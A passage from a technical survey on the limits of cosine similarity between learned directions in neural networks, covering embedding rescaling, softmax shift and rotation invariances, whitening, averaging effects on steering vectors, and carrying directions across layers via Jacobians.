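The first objective depends on $A$ and $B$ only through their product, so multiplying the columns of $A$ by the entries of a diagonal matrix $D$ and dividing the columns of $B$ by the same entries leaves every prediction unchanged. But this rescaling changes the cosines between items. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes the cosine between any two different items zero, while another gives nonzero cosines that reflect the data.

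The second objective penalises the two sets of embeddings separately, which fixes $D$. The embeddings can still be rotated, but rotation preserves cosines, so the cosines are unique. The penalty determines them, however, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of semantic similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, they plotted item cosines for three rescalings of one solution to the first objective and for the unique solution to the second. The four plots differed widely, although the data were the same.

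In a reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts this analysis but attributes the problem to the training objective. Bouhsine argues that if training requires every item embedding to have length 1, rescaling by $D$ is ruled out because it would break that requirement. Dividing by length after training doesn't help, since the arbitrary $D$ has already changed the angles. On this view, cosines are meaningful for models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions and normalises its embeddings before computing the loss.

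The argument requires enough items in varied positions, a condition that Bouhsine's proof omits. The unit vectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ both keep length 1 when their coordinates are multiplied by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and $\sqrt{0.5}$, yet their cosine goes from 0 to 0.5. This happens because each vector gains as much squared length on one axis as it loses on the other. With many items in varied positions, no diagonal $D$ can change the cosines while preserving every length. But the first objective also permits any invertible matrix in place of $D$, and ruling out every matrix except rotations takes at least $k(k+1)/2$ items, where $k$ is the number of dimensions. The simulation by Steck and colleagues had 50 dimensions, so it would need at least 1,275 items, but it had only 1,000. Models trained on millions of examples are well past this threshold.

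The last step of a transformer closely resembles the recommender model, since a token's score is the dot product of the final activation and an unembedding vector. Most models also multiply each coordinate of the normalised activation by a learned gain. Doubling one gain and halving the matching entry of every unembedding vector leaves every score unchanged, but it can change the cosines between unembedding vectors. These cosines therefore depend on how the model divides scale between gains and unembeddings, which is the same freedom that Steck and colleagues found. Bouhsine's remedy doesn't apply, because language models normalise the activation but usually don't fix the length of the unembedding vectors.

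Neither paper establishes whether the cosine between concept directions in earlier layers depends on the coordinates. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they prove their results only for linear models. A difference in means is also not a trained embedding, so a training objective could not constrain its length.

### Shifting every unembedding vector

Unembedding vectors have another freedom, which comes from the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. If $h$ is the final activation and $u_y$ the unembedding vector of token $y$, then

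$$p(y \mid h) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_y}}{\sum_z e^{h \cdot u_z}}.$$

Adding the same vector $c$ to every unembedding vector adds $h \cdot c$ to every token's score. This amount depends on the input but not on the token, so the factor $e^{h \cdot c}$ appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels.

Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, turned this into a theorem about any softmax classifier, including image classifiers and language models. For any two different unembedding vectors, some other model gives the same probabilities for all labels and all inputs but has a cosine of −1 between the two vectors, and a further model has a cosine of 1. Finding a suitable $c$ is easy:

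$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(u_a + u_b) \;\Rightarrow\; u_a + c = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_a - u_b), \quad u_b + c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(u_a - u_b);$$

$$c = u_b - 2u_a \;\Rightarrow\; u_a + c = u_b - u_a, \quad u_b + c = 2(u_b - u_a).$$

The first choice makes the vectors point in opposite directions, and the second makes them parallel. For $u_a = (1, 1)$ and $u_b = (1, -1)$, which have a cosine of 0, the first shift gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ and the second gives $(0, -2)$ and $(0, -4)$. In all three models, the odds of token $a$ against token $b$ are $e^{h \cdot (u_a - u_b)} = e^{2h_2}$, where $h_2$ is the second entry of $h$. Geometrically, a shift moves the origin while the tips of the vectors stay fixed relative to one another. An origin midway between the two tips gives a cosine of −1, and one on the same line beyond either tip gives 1. An origin off the line can give any value in between.

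Subtracting the mean of all unembedding vectors removes the ambiguity, because every shifted copy of a model has the same centred vectors. Nielsen shows that the centred cosines still fail to predict which tokens are probable together, and that fixing the vectors' lengths provides no guarantee either. Three labels at 120 degrees to one another illustrate both points:

$$u_a = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad u_b = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad u_c = (-1, 0).$$

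These vectors have mean zero and length 1, and every pair has a cosine of −0.5. For the activation $h = (4, 0)$, the scores are 2, 2 and −4, so labels $a$ and $b$ each have a probability of almost one half despite their negative cosine. Two tokens whose vectors have a high cosine can also have very different probabilities. If their vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.99, they still differ by a vector of length 0.14. RMS normalisation, a common method, gives a 4,096-dimensional activation a length of 64 before gains. An activation of that length pointing along the difference can favour one token over the other by more than 8,000 to 1.

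*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, shows what the cosines do determine. In a sigmoid classifier, each label is present or absent independently of the others, depending on whether its score is positive. The sign of a score depends only on directions, so the cosines between all pairs of label vectors determine which combinations of labels the model can predict. In a softmax classifier, label $a$ ranks above label $b$ when $h \cdot (u_a - u_b)$ is positive. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all such differences of unembedding vectors determine which rankings are possible. In their example, two models have identical cosines between unembedding vectors, but only one can ever rank the third class first.

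*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a softmax model keeps its probabilities under any change $u \to A(u - c)$, $h \to A^{-\top}h$. A concept direction computed from word pairs, such as the difference between the unembedding vectors of "king" and "queen", does not depend on $c$, because subtraction cancels it, but it still depends on $A$. The cosines between differences determine which rankings are possible, but many sets of cosines allow the same rankings.

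The theorem covers label vectors and the probabilities computed from them. Many language models are tied, meaning that they use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Shifting that matrix would also change the input embeddings, so the equivalent shifted model needs separate input and output matrices. Tying also affects the geometry that training produces. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that nearly all the models with the least orthogonal token embeddings were tied.

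One defence of cosines between unembedding vectors is that training yields one particular set of weights, so the angles between the vectors are a fact about that model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts this, but asks for evidence that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs before anyone uses them to explain more than that one run. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, may make the angles somewhat more stable because it favours the centred version of the vectors. Among all shifts of a set of vectors, the one with mean zero has the smallest total squared length. The cosines would then depend partly on the penalty, as in the second recommender objective.

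### Rotations of the residual stream

Earlier layers allow less freedom. Before each attention step and each MLP, a typical current transformer divides the residual-stream vector by its root-mean-square value. A rotation $Q$ doesn't change a vector's length, so normalising and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalising:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

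*SliceGPT* (2024), a method for making models smaller, uses this to prove that rotating the residual stream can leave a model's output unchanged. Rotating the token embeddings replaces $x$ with $Qx$. Each matrix that reads from the stream becomes $WQ^\top$, which cancels the rotation, so attention and the MLP receive the same numbers as before. Each matrix that writes to the stream becomes $QW$, so the layer adds $Qf(x)$ instead of $f(x)$, and the sum is $Qx + Qf(x) = Q(x + f(x))$. At the output, the unembedding vectors become $Qu$, and every score is $(Qu) \cdot (Qh) = u \cdot h$. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same $Q$, since they all add to or read from one running sum.

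Rotations preserve dot products, so they also preserve cosines. If the same model is stored in two different rotated forms, the cosine between any two concept directions is the same in both, although individual coordinates can differ. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to get rid of very large coordinates, which make it difficult to store activations at low precision. The rotation spreads the variation along those coordinates over many others without removing it, so the cosines stay the same.

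If the coordinates are rescaled unequally before the normalisation step, the next layer's weights can't compensate. Tripling the first coordinate of the activation $(1, 1)$ increases its length from $\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{10}$, so normalising it and then dividing the first coordinate by 3 gives about 0.45 times the normalised original. Tripling the first coordinate of $(0, 1)$ changes nothing, so no fixed change to the weights can correct both. The rescaling that made the cosine between $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ anything from −0.8 to 0.8 is therefore unavailable in the residual stream of such a model.

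The gains complicate the proof, because a separate multiplier for each coordinate doesn't commute with rotation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard solution, which is to multiply the gains into the next layer's weights. This doesn't change the residual stream, so cosines between difference-in-means directions taken from the stream stay the same. But it does change the reading vectors, so folding in the final gains can change the cosine between, for example, a steering direction and a token's unembedding vector. The folded version is the natural one, since it includes everything the model does to the normalised activation before scoring it.

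Older models often use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates before dividing by their spread. Subtracting the average removes the component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so a general rotation no longer commutes with the normalisation. SliceGPT rewrites such models in an equivalent RMSNorm form. In the original form, the component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ has no effect on the output, but it can still raise or lower the cosine between two directions. Subtracting the average coordinate from each direction before taking the cosine removes this component.

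*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves the same invariance because a test of whether two models share an origin has to detect copies whose weights were rotated to hide the copying. These proofs show that such rotations don't change a model's outputs, but not that every model with the same outputs is a rotated copy. Two separately trained models could compute the same function and have different cosines between their residual directions.

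The location within the layer also matters. Inside an attention head, the model takes dot products between query vectors and key vectors to decide how much each token attends to the others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* notes that these dot products stay the same if the keys are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the queries by its inverse transpose. Fewer such changes are possible in models with rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Each pair can still have its own scale, which is enough to change the cosines between keys. KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys, uses these cosines to choose which keys to discard, so two models that compute the same function could discard different tokens. To avoid this, the paper proposes using the mean squared change in attention score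 when one key replaces another.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

A cosine between residual directions can be the same in every rotated copy of a model and still be a poor guide to meaning. The stored coordinates give equal weight to every dimension, even if activations hardly vary along some of them. An alternative is to choose an inner product for the question at hand. For two reading vectors, taking $M$ to be the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations gives

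$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}},$$

which is the correlation between their scores. This is why the two preference directions with a cosine near zero could still give strongly correlated scores. For two differences in means, the corresponding choice is $\Sigma^{-1}$, with $\Sigma$ computed within classes. The resulting cosine equals the correlation, within a class, between the scores of the two Fisher discriminants. Neither quantity changes under any invertible change of coordinates, because the covariance changes along with the vectors.

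Park, Choe and Veitch applied this idea to unembedding vectors in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as the sex of the person a word refers to and the language of the word can. They looked for an inner product that makes such concepts orthogonal, and called it the causal inner product. Their choice is

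$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v,$$

where $\gamma$ is the unembedding vector of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. It is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors and then using the ordinary dot product. If two concept differences are $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ and the unembeddings have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the ordinary cosine is 0.6. Whitening halves the first coordinate, which gives $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and a cosine of 0.

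Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be vectors that each change one of two causally separable concepts when added to the final activation. Park and colleagues assume that the dot products of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ with a random word's unembedding vector $\gamma$ are independent, so the covariance of these dot products, $\lambda_1^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\lambda_2$, is zero. If the matching unembedding directions are $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\lambda_1$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\lambda_2$, they are therefore orthogonal under the causal inner product. Multiplying by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ converts a vector for changing a concept into one for measuring it, which is why *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits this inner product with unifying probing and steering.

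An advantage of whitening over the raw dot product is that cosines between differences of unembedding vectors stay the same when every unembedding vector $u$ changes to $A(u - c)$. The covariance changes to $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top$, and the matrices cancel in the causal inner product of any two differences. The cosines do depend on how the average weights the vocabulary, because counting rare words as heavily as common ones gives a different covariance from weighting words by frequency.

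The main objection to the evidence comes from *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), which argues that orthogonality results of this kind are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Whitening makes the variance equal in all directions, so cosines between unrelated vectors are as close to zero as those between random directions, and almost any two concepts look orthogonal. The paper also reports that random, untrained unembeddings have the same geometry after whitening as trained ones.

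Part of the dispute concerns a follow-up paper by Park and colleagues on hierarchies of concepts. It reports that the vector for a broad category such as "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between a narrower category's vector and the broad one. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier post, made the same criticism. In the discussion of that post, one of Park's co-authors agreed that the experiments had lacked baselines and described new ones. When the researchers replaced the true parent category with a random one, the cosines were no longer near zero. The co-author took this as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the orthogonality.

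The random-parent baseline is weaker than it looks because meaningless groups of words would give the same contrast between true and random parents. Suppose a parent's vector $p$ is the plain average of the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ of its subcategories. Then the average of $(v_i - p) \cdot p$ over the subcategories is exactly zero, whatever the words mean. For an unrelated parent $q$, $(v_i - q) \cdot q$ is about $-\|q\|^2$, which is negative because $q$ appears on both sides with opposite signs. The paper's other new baseline, which shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words, suits this problem better because it removes the meaning but preserves which words belong to which category.

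The objection applies less to high cosines. Whitening narrows the null distribution, so if the two directions share no baseline, a whitened cosine of 0.3 in 4,096 dimensions is far outside the range expected for unrelated vectors. A whitened cosine near zero is not very informative by itself, because both separate and unrelated concepts produce it.

Park and colleagues derive their inner product for the final activation and the unembedding vectors. Applying the method to an earlier layer of the residual stream requires a different covariance, because that layer has its own activation space. A Jacobian can map the inner product back to that layer, but the result then depends on the input. Whitening with the layer's own activations is simpler, but the covariance matrix has no inverse unless the sample has more activations than dimensions. Even a larger sample estimates the smallest variances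 poorly. Whitening divides by these variances, which adds noise to both directions and pulls their cosine towards zero.

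## What does averaging over examples do to a cosine?

A difference-in-means direction is an average whatever coordinates are used. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that for equally weighted matched pairs of examples, subtracting the two class means gives the same vector as averaging the within-pair differences. Two such averages can have a cosine above 0.9 even when two individual within-pair differences typically have a cosine of 0.1.

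### A shared part plus variation

Suppose the vector for example $i$ is $x_i = m + e_i$, where $m$ is the same in every example and the parts $e_i$ are independent, with mean zero and a variance of $s$ summed over all coordinates. As with raw activations that have a common vector, two examples then have a cosine of about

$$\cos(x_i, x_j) \approx \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + s}.$$

Averaging $n$ examples leaves $m$ as it is and divides the variance by $n$. Two means, each from its own $n$ examples, have a cosine of about

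$$\cos(\bar{x}, \bar{x}') \approx \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + s/n}.$$

With $\|m\|^2 = 1$ and $s = 9$, the cosine between two single examples is 0.1. It rises to 0.53 between two means of 10 examples, 0.91 between means of 90 and 0.99 between means of 1,000. The second formula is the reliability of a direction estimated from $n$ examples. Calling it reliability treats $e_i$ as error, but $e_i$ can also contain the topic, the wording and the particular way the concept appears in that text.

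The 0.91 shows that a common component exists, because if $m$ were zero, the cosine between means of separate examples would average zero at any sample size. But $m$ need not dominate any single example. Here it accounts for a tenth of an example's squared length, so each example has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.1} = 0.32$ with $m$, an angle of 72 degrees. Any nonzero $m$ gives a cosine near 1 if $n$ is large enough, so the cosine between two means depends partly on sample size.

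*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measures both parts for the uses of individual tokens in older models such as BERT and GPT-2. In layer 6 of BERT, the uses of "once" have an average squared length of 494.1, of which 239.9 comes from the mean and 254.2 from the variance. The total for "winked" is similar, 485.6, but the mean accounts for 404.5 of it. By the first formula, two uses of "once" have a cosine of about 0.49, and two uses of "winked" have a cosine of about 0.83. Between two means of 100 uses each, the cosines would be 0.99 for "once" and 0.998 for "winked", so averaging hides nearly all of the difference between the two words.

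Part of $m$ can also be unrelated to the word or concept. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) sorted activations from layer 6 of the small language model Pythia-160m into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.362 between the cluster means. Centring the activations reduced this to 0.002, so the component the clusters shared was just the general mean. A difference in means subtracts out the general mean, but anything else that differs in the same way in every pair remains in $m$.

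### Cancellation

The variation around a mean can be systematic. Suppose a concept appears as $(1, 3)$ in one context and as $(1, -3)$ in another. The second coordinate is three times as large as the first in magnitude in both instances, but it cancels in the mean, which is $(1, 0)$. The mean therefore has a cosine of 1 with a direction $(1, 0)$ from some other source. Each instance has a cosine of only 0.32 with that direction, and the two instances have a cosine of −0.8 with each other.

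If the two contexts are equally common, this concept has $\|m\|^2 = 1$ and $s = 9$, the same values as before. But the context fully determines the variation, so none of it is noise. Comparing random halves of the data wouldn't reveal this, because each half contains both contexts in roughly equal numbers and the two half-means agree. If the data is split by context instead, the two context means have a cosine of −0.8.

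Directions for truth behave in a similar way. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that true and false affirmative statements separate along one direction in a language model's activations, while true and false negated statements separate along another. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes both in the model Qwen2.5-1.5B as differences in means between true and false statements, $t_A$ from affirmative statements and $t_N$ from negated ones. It then combines them:

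$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N, \qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N.$$

The general direction $t_G$ is the part that $t_A$ and $t_N$ share, and the polarity direction $t_P$ is the part that changes sign when a statement is negated. If $t_A = (1, 3)$ and $t_N = (1, -3)$, then $t_G$ points along the first axis and $t_P$ along the second. A difference in means from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements contains only the general part. If 90% of the statements were affirmative, the difference in means would be $(1, 2.4)$, whose cosine with $t_G$ is 0.38. The result therefore depends on the mix of examples as well as on the model. *Truth is Universal* trained its classifiers on balanced numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

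*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that at layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. A balanced average at that layer would cancel the polarity component and keep the smaller general one. By the middle layers, the general direction was the stronger of the two.

The general direction is more than an artifact of averaging, though. *Truth is Universal* reports that some statements separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, apparently because the model treats them as neither affirmative nor negated. These statements, which do not affect the average of $t_A$ and $t_N$, are the evidence that $t_G$ can occur by itself.

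### The length of the mean

Cancellation shortens a mean, and the cosine discards length. A second number can report it. Scale each vector to length 1, so that $u_i = x_i / \|x_i\|$, and take the length of the average:

$$R = \left\| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \right\|.$$

Statisticians who study directions call $R$ the mean resultant length (*Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds*, 2024). $R$ is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and 0 when they cancel completely.

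$R$ determines the average cosine between pairs. Squaring the sum of the unit vectors gives $n$ terms equal to 1, one for each vector with itself, and $n(n-1)$ cosines between different vectors. If $\bar{c}$ is the average of those cosines, then $n^2R^2 = n + n(n-1)\bar{c}$, and so

$$\bar{c} = \frac{nR^2 - 1}{n - 1}.$$

For the vectors $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, $R^2$ is 0.1 and $n$ is 2, so the average pairwise cosine $\bar{c}$ is $-0.8$. For large $n$, $\bar{c}$ is close to $R^2$.

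$R$ also equals the average cosine between the vectors and their mean direction. This makes the vectors look more aligned than the average pairwise cosine does, since an $R$ of 0.32 in a large set corresponds to a pairwise average of only 0.1. $R$ is also above zero for unrelated directions, because each vector is part of the mean it is compared with. For $n$ unrelated directions, $R$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so ten of them also give 0.32. The identity removes this effect, giving $\bar{c} = 0$ when $n = 10$ and $R^2 = 0.1$.

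*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports lengths from which $R$ can be estimated. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a steering vector in Llama 2-7B-Chat by averaging many activation differences, each between two opposite answers to the same question. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that steered best, and more than four times as long for those that steered worst. Dividing the steering vector's length by the typical difference's length therefore gives about 0.5 for the best and below 0.25 for the worst. This ratio is a version of $R$ that gives longer differences more weight, but the lengths varied little within each dataset, so the weighting should matter little. The average pairwise cosine is approximately $R^2$, so it must have been roughly 0.25 for the best behaviours and below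 0.06 for the worst.

Yet for most behaviours, Braun found that a vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the one computed from all 500. Because the 100 pairs were among the 500, even unrelated differences would give a cosine of about $\sqrt{100/500} = 0.45$. Under the shared-part model, a pairwise cosine of only 0.06 would give about 0.94. Braun's result therefore shows that 100 pairs are usually enough to estimate the mean, but the differences from individual pairs could still be nearly at right angles to one another.

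Strong agreement also doesn't show what the examples have in common. Braun replaced the opposite answers with opposite instructions, to show the behaviour or to avoid it. For most behaviours, the vectors from just 10 pairs then had cosines above 0.95 with the full-data vector, probably because every pair now differed by the same instruction text. The resulting vectors did not steer more reliably.

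Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias*, use $R$ to measure how alike a model's token representations become from layer to layer. They point out that alternatives based on singular values, which measure how much of a set of vectors lies along a few lines, count opposite vectors as alike. For example, if "good" has the representation $v$ and "bad" has $-v$, the two lie on one line. $R$ is 0 for this pair and 1 for two copies of $v$.

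$R$ can also be the same for sets with different structures. It is 0.32 both for a large set scattered evenly around one direction, with $\|m\|^2 = 1$ and $s = 9$, and for an equal mix of $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. The distribution of pairwise cosines distinguishes the two. In a space with thousands of effective dimensions, nearly all pairs in the scattered set have cosines close to 0.1. In the mix, half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half have a cosine of −0.8. A histogram of pairwise cosines, which Braun also considers, is therefore a useful addition to $R$.

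### Three averages of the same data

A researcher comparing two sets of vectors can average before taking the cosine or afterwards. For two sets of unit vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$ with means $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$, the results are related by

$$\frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i,j} a_i \cdot b_j = \bar{a} \cdot \bar{b} = R_A R_B \cos(\bar{a}, \bar{b}).$$

The mean of the cosines equals the cosine of the means multiplied by both resultant lengths. The main reason to report $R$ beside a cosine of means is that readers can then work out how well individual examples align. For example, if two mean directions have a cosine of 0.9 and each has an $R$ of 0.3, the cosines between their individual examples average 0.08.

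A third option is to average the absolute values of the cosines. Take two samples of the concept with two contexts, each half $(1, 3)$ and half $(1, -3)$:

| Summary | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of means | Do the two sets have the same average direction? | 1 |
| Mean of cosines | How well does an example from one set align with an example from the other? | 0.1 |
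| Mean absolute cosine | How close are the lines on which the examples lie, whichever way they point? | 0.9 |

Linguists study how a word's meaning has changed by comparing its activations in older and newer texts, and they have compared two ways of measuring the change in detail. Prototype distance is 1 minus the cosine between the two mean activations. Average pairwise distance is 1 minus the mean cosine between older and newer uses. According to *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024), the intuition is that prototype distance captures a shift in the word's dominant meaning, while average pairwise distance captures a shift in how many meanings it has.

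The identity complicates the second reading. If a word's uses don't change, its prototype distance is 0, but its average pairwise distance is $1 - R^2$. By the BERT figures above, that would be about 0.5 for "once" and 0.17 for "winked". Average pairwise distance is thus high for words with varied uses, even when their variety stays the same.

Prototype distance has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss a new sense that is still rare. Suppose a new sense, perpendicular to the old one, makes up 5% of a word's recent uses. The recent mean is then $(0.95, 0.05)$, and its cosine with the old mean is still 0.999. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, argue that both standard measures can obscure such local changes. They propose matching each use with its most similar use from the other period and averaging those distances. In seven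 languages, they correlated each measure's ranking of words with human ratings of change. With a model trained to distinguish word senses, the correlations were 0.643 for prototype distance and 0.635 for pairwise distance. With general multilingual models, both fell to about 0.35, compared with about 0.40 for the matching methods.

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) use a cosine of means even though their main interest is the variation between inputs. Their method changes a model's attention weights so that the effect on its activations depends on the input. To test whether this effect reduces to one fixed direction for each concept, they average the displacement of the activations over inputs and compute the cosine between this average and a difference-in-means direction. They caution that a low value doesn't rule out some other fixed direction. A value near 1 would also leave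 the question open, because displacements that differ greatly between inputs can still have an average that points along the difference in means. The $R$ of the displacements would address the question directly.

The mean absolute cosine suits directions whose sign is arbitrary. *PaCE* (2024) takes absolute values because it extracts concept vectors as principal directions, which have no preferred sign. Kocielnik and colleagues average absolute cosines between risk-taking directions over layers and over four models. Their directions do have a meaningful sign, from cautious to risk-seeking, so cosines of 0.3 in one model and −0.3 in another would have a mean absolute value of 0.3 and look like consistent overlap. The sign makes no difference for their main use, which is projecting one direction out of another.

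Positive and negative cosines don't cancel when you average their absolute values, so the mean absolute cosine of random directions is about $0.8/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.11 for an effective dimension $D$ of 50. Averaging over more pairs, layers or models estimates this value more precisely but doesn't lower it.

### Weighting by length

The identities for $R$ assume unit vectors, but most steering vectors are averages of vectors that haven't been scaled to length 1. In such an average, a vector twice as long counts twice as much, so one long vector can dominate. For example, the mean of nine copies of $(1, 0)$ and one $(0, 20)$ is $(0.9, 2)$, whose cosine with $(1, 0)$ is 0.41. Scaling every vector to length 1 first gives a mean of $(0.9, 0.1)$ and a cosine of 0.99.

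*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) measures how much more a feature responds to texts that should activate it than to neutral texts. The paper compares features from different methods, whose sets of texts differ, so it uses the activations' average cosine with the feature, which doesn't depend on their norms as the average dot product does.

The unscaled mean is the right one for predicting an average displacement, because longer differences move the activation further. To test whether examples agree in direction, the differences should be scaled to unit length so that every example counts equally. Someone who does both should compute $R$ from the unit vectors and check that the scaled and unscaled means point the same way.

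### When the mean is the right object

When every input gets the same displacement, as in additive steering, the mean difference is the natural choice because it has the smallest average squared distance to the individual differences of any fixed vector. It can still fit badly. With $\|m\|^2 = 1$ and $s = 9$, 90% of the squared length of a typical difference remains unmatched. Braun argues that adding any fixed vector is too simple an intervention for behaviours with low agreement.

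Averaging vectors is also appropriate when they differ only by measurement noise. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains several vectors for each concept, each with a different random set of comparison examples, and reports the mean cosine between the vectors for two concepts. That figure describes how similar a single vector for one concept typically is to a single vector for the other. If the choice of random set only adds noise, averaging each concept's vectors before taking the cosine gives a better estimate of the angle between the concepts, and usually a larger cosine.

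*Word Embeddings* (2020) reports this increase for word vectors trained 128 times on shuffled copies of the Finnish Wikipedia. Averaging aligned vectors from different runs made the cosines between 5,000 random pairs of words less variable but higher on average. The paper calls the increase a bias. It arises because the average of two different unit vectors is shorter than 1, so computing the cosine involves dividing by smaller lengths. If the runs differ only by noise, though, the increase is a correction, because the noise had lowered the cosine in each run.

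*Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) shows that if unit vectors $x_i$ follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which scatters them evenly around a preferred direction $\mu$, their normalised sum is the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\mu$. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of a sample is $\kappa \sum_i \mu \cdot x_i$, where $\kappa$ measures how tightly the vectors cluster. The unit vector $\mu$ that maximises this points along $\sum_i x_i$.

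The examples can scatter widely and still meet this condition. In thousands of dimensions, a distribution with one preferred direction can have an $R$ of 0.3 or less, so a low $R$ alone is not a reason to reject the mean. Structure in the variation is a better reason. To look for it, a researcher can group the examples by a factor such as negation, topic or language, compute each group's mean, and compare the cosines between these means with the cosines between the means of random groups of the same size. If the two sets of cosines are about the same, the factor has little effect on the direction. If the cosines are much lower for the groups sorted by the factor, the overall mean blends several directions, and each group needs its own direction.

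## What happens to a cosine when directions are carried to another layer?

A direction from layer 10 and one from layer 20 have the same number of entries, so their cosine can be computed. But they belong to different activation spaces, and the layers in between may have changed what each entry stands for. A researcher can carry the first direction to layer 20 using the layers in between, then compare the two there. Carrying a direction this way preserves its effect on the output to first order, but can greatly change its angle with other directions.

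### The Jacobian on a single input

Let $h$ be the activation at an earlier layer and $g(h)$ the activation that the model computes from it at a later layer, with the rest of the input fixed. The Jacobian is the matrix

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial h_j}.$$

If an experimenter adds a small vector $v$ to $h$, the later activation changes by approximately $Jv$. The approximation gets worse as $v$ gets longer, and steering vectors are often long.

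The Jacobian depends on the input because attention, normalisation and the MLPs are nonlinear. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes Jacobians from the input embeddings to the final output vector in open models with up to 70 billion parameters. It mostly uses a "detached" Jacobian, which treats the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates as constants. Multiplying the detached Jacobian by the input reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$, whereas the ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce it.

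The ordinary Jacobian is still the right one for carrying a direction, because it gives the effect of a small change in the input. For example, many MLPs use the function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, which has value 0.73 and slope 0.93 at $x = 1$. The detached slope, which treats the sigmoid factor as constant, is 0.73, so multiplying it by $x$ gives the correct value. But if $x$ rises by 0.01, the function rises by 0.0093, as the ordinary slope predicts, not 0.0073.

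Golden's matrices differ for every input sequence, so carrying a direction from layer 10 to layer 20 gives a different result on each input unless the researcher averages the Jacobians.

### Forward for writing, backward for reading

A steering vector $v$ changes activations, so it goes forward and becomes $Jv$. A probe $u$ at the later layer gives the score $u \cdot g(h)$. The gradient of this score with respect to $h$ is $J^\top u$, so a reading direction goes backward. Both routes predict the same effect:

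$$u \cdot (Jv) = u^\top J v = (J^\top u)^\top v = (J^\top u) \cdot v.$$

The left side measures the carried steering vector at the later layer, and the right side measures the original steering vector with the carried probe. This equality does not hold for cosines, because $J$ and $J^\top$ change the vectors' lengths.

For example, let $J = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. Take the steering vector $v = (1, 1)$ and the probe $u = (0, 1)$. At the later layer, $Jv = (10, 1)$, which has a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.10 with $u$. At the earlier layer, $J^\top u = (0, 1)$, which also has a dot product of 1 with $v$, but a cosine of 0.71. The probe and the steering vector are almost perpendicular at the later layer and 45 degrees apart at the earlier one, although the predicted change in the score is the same.

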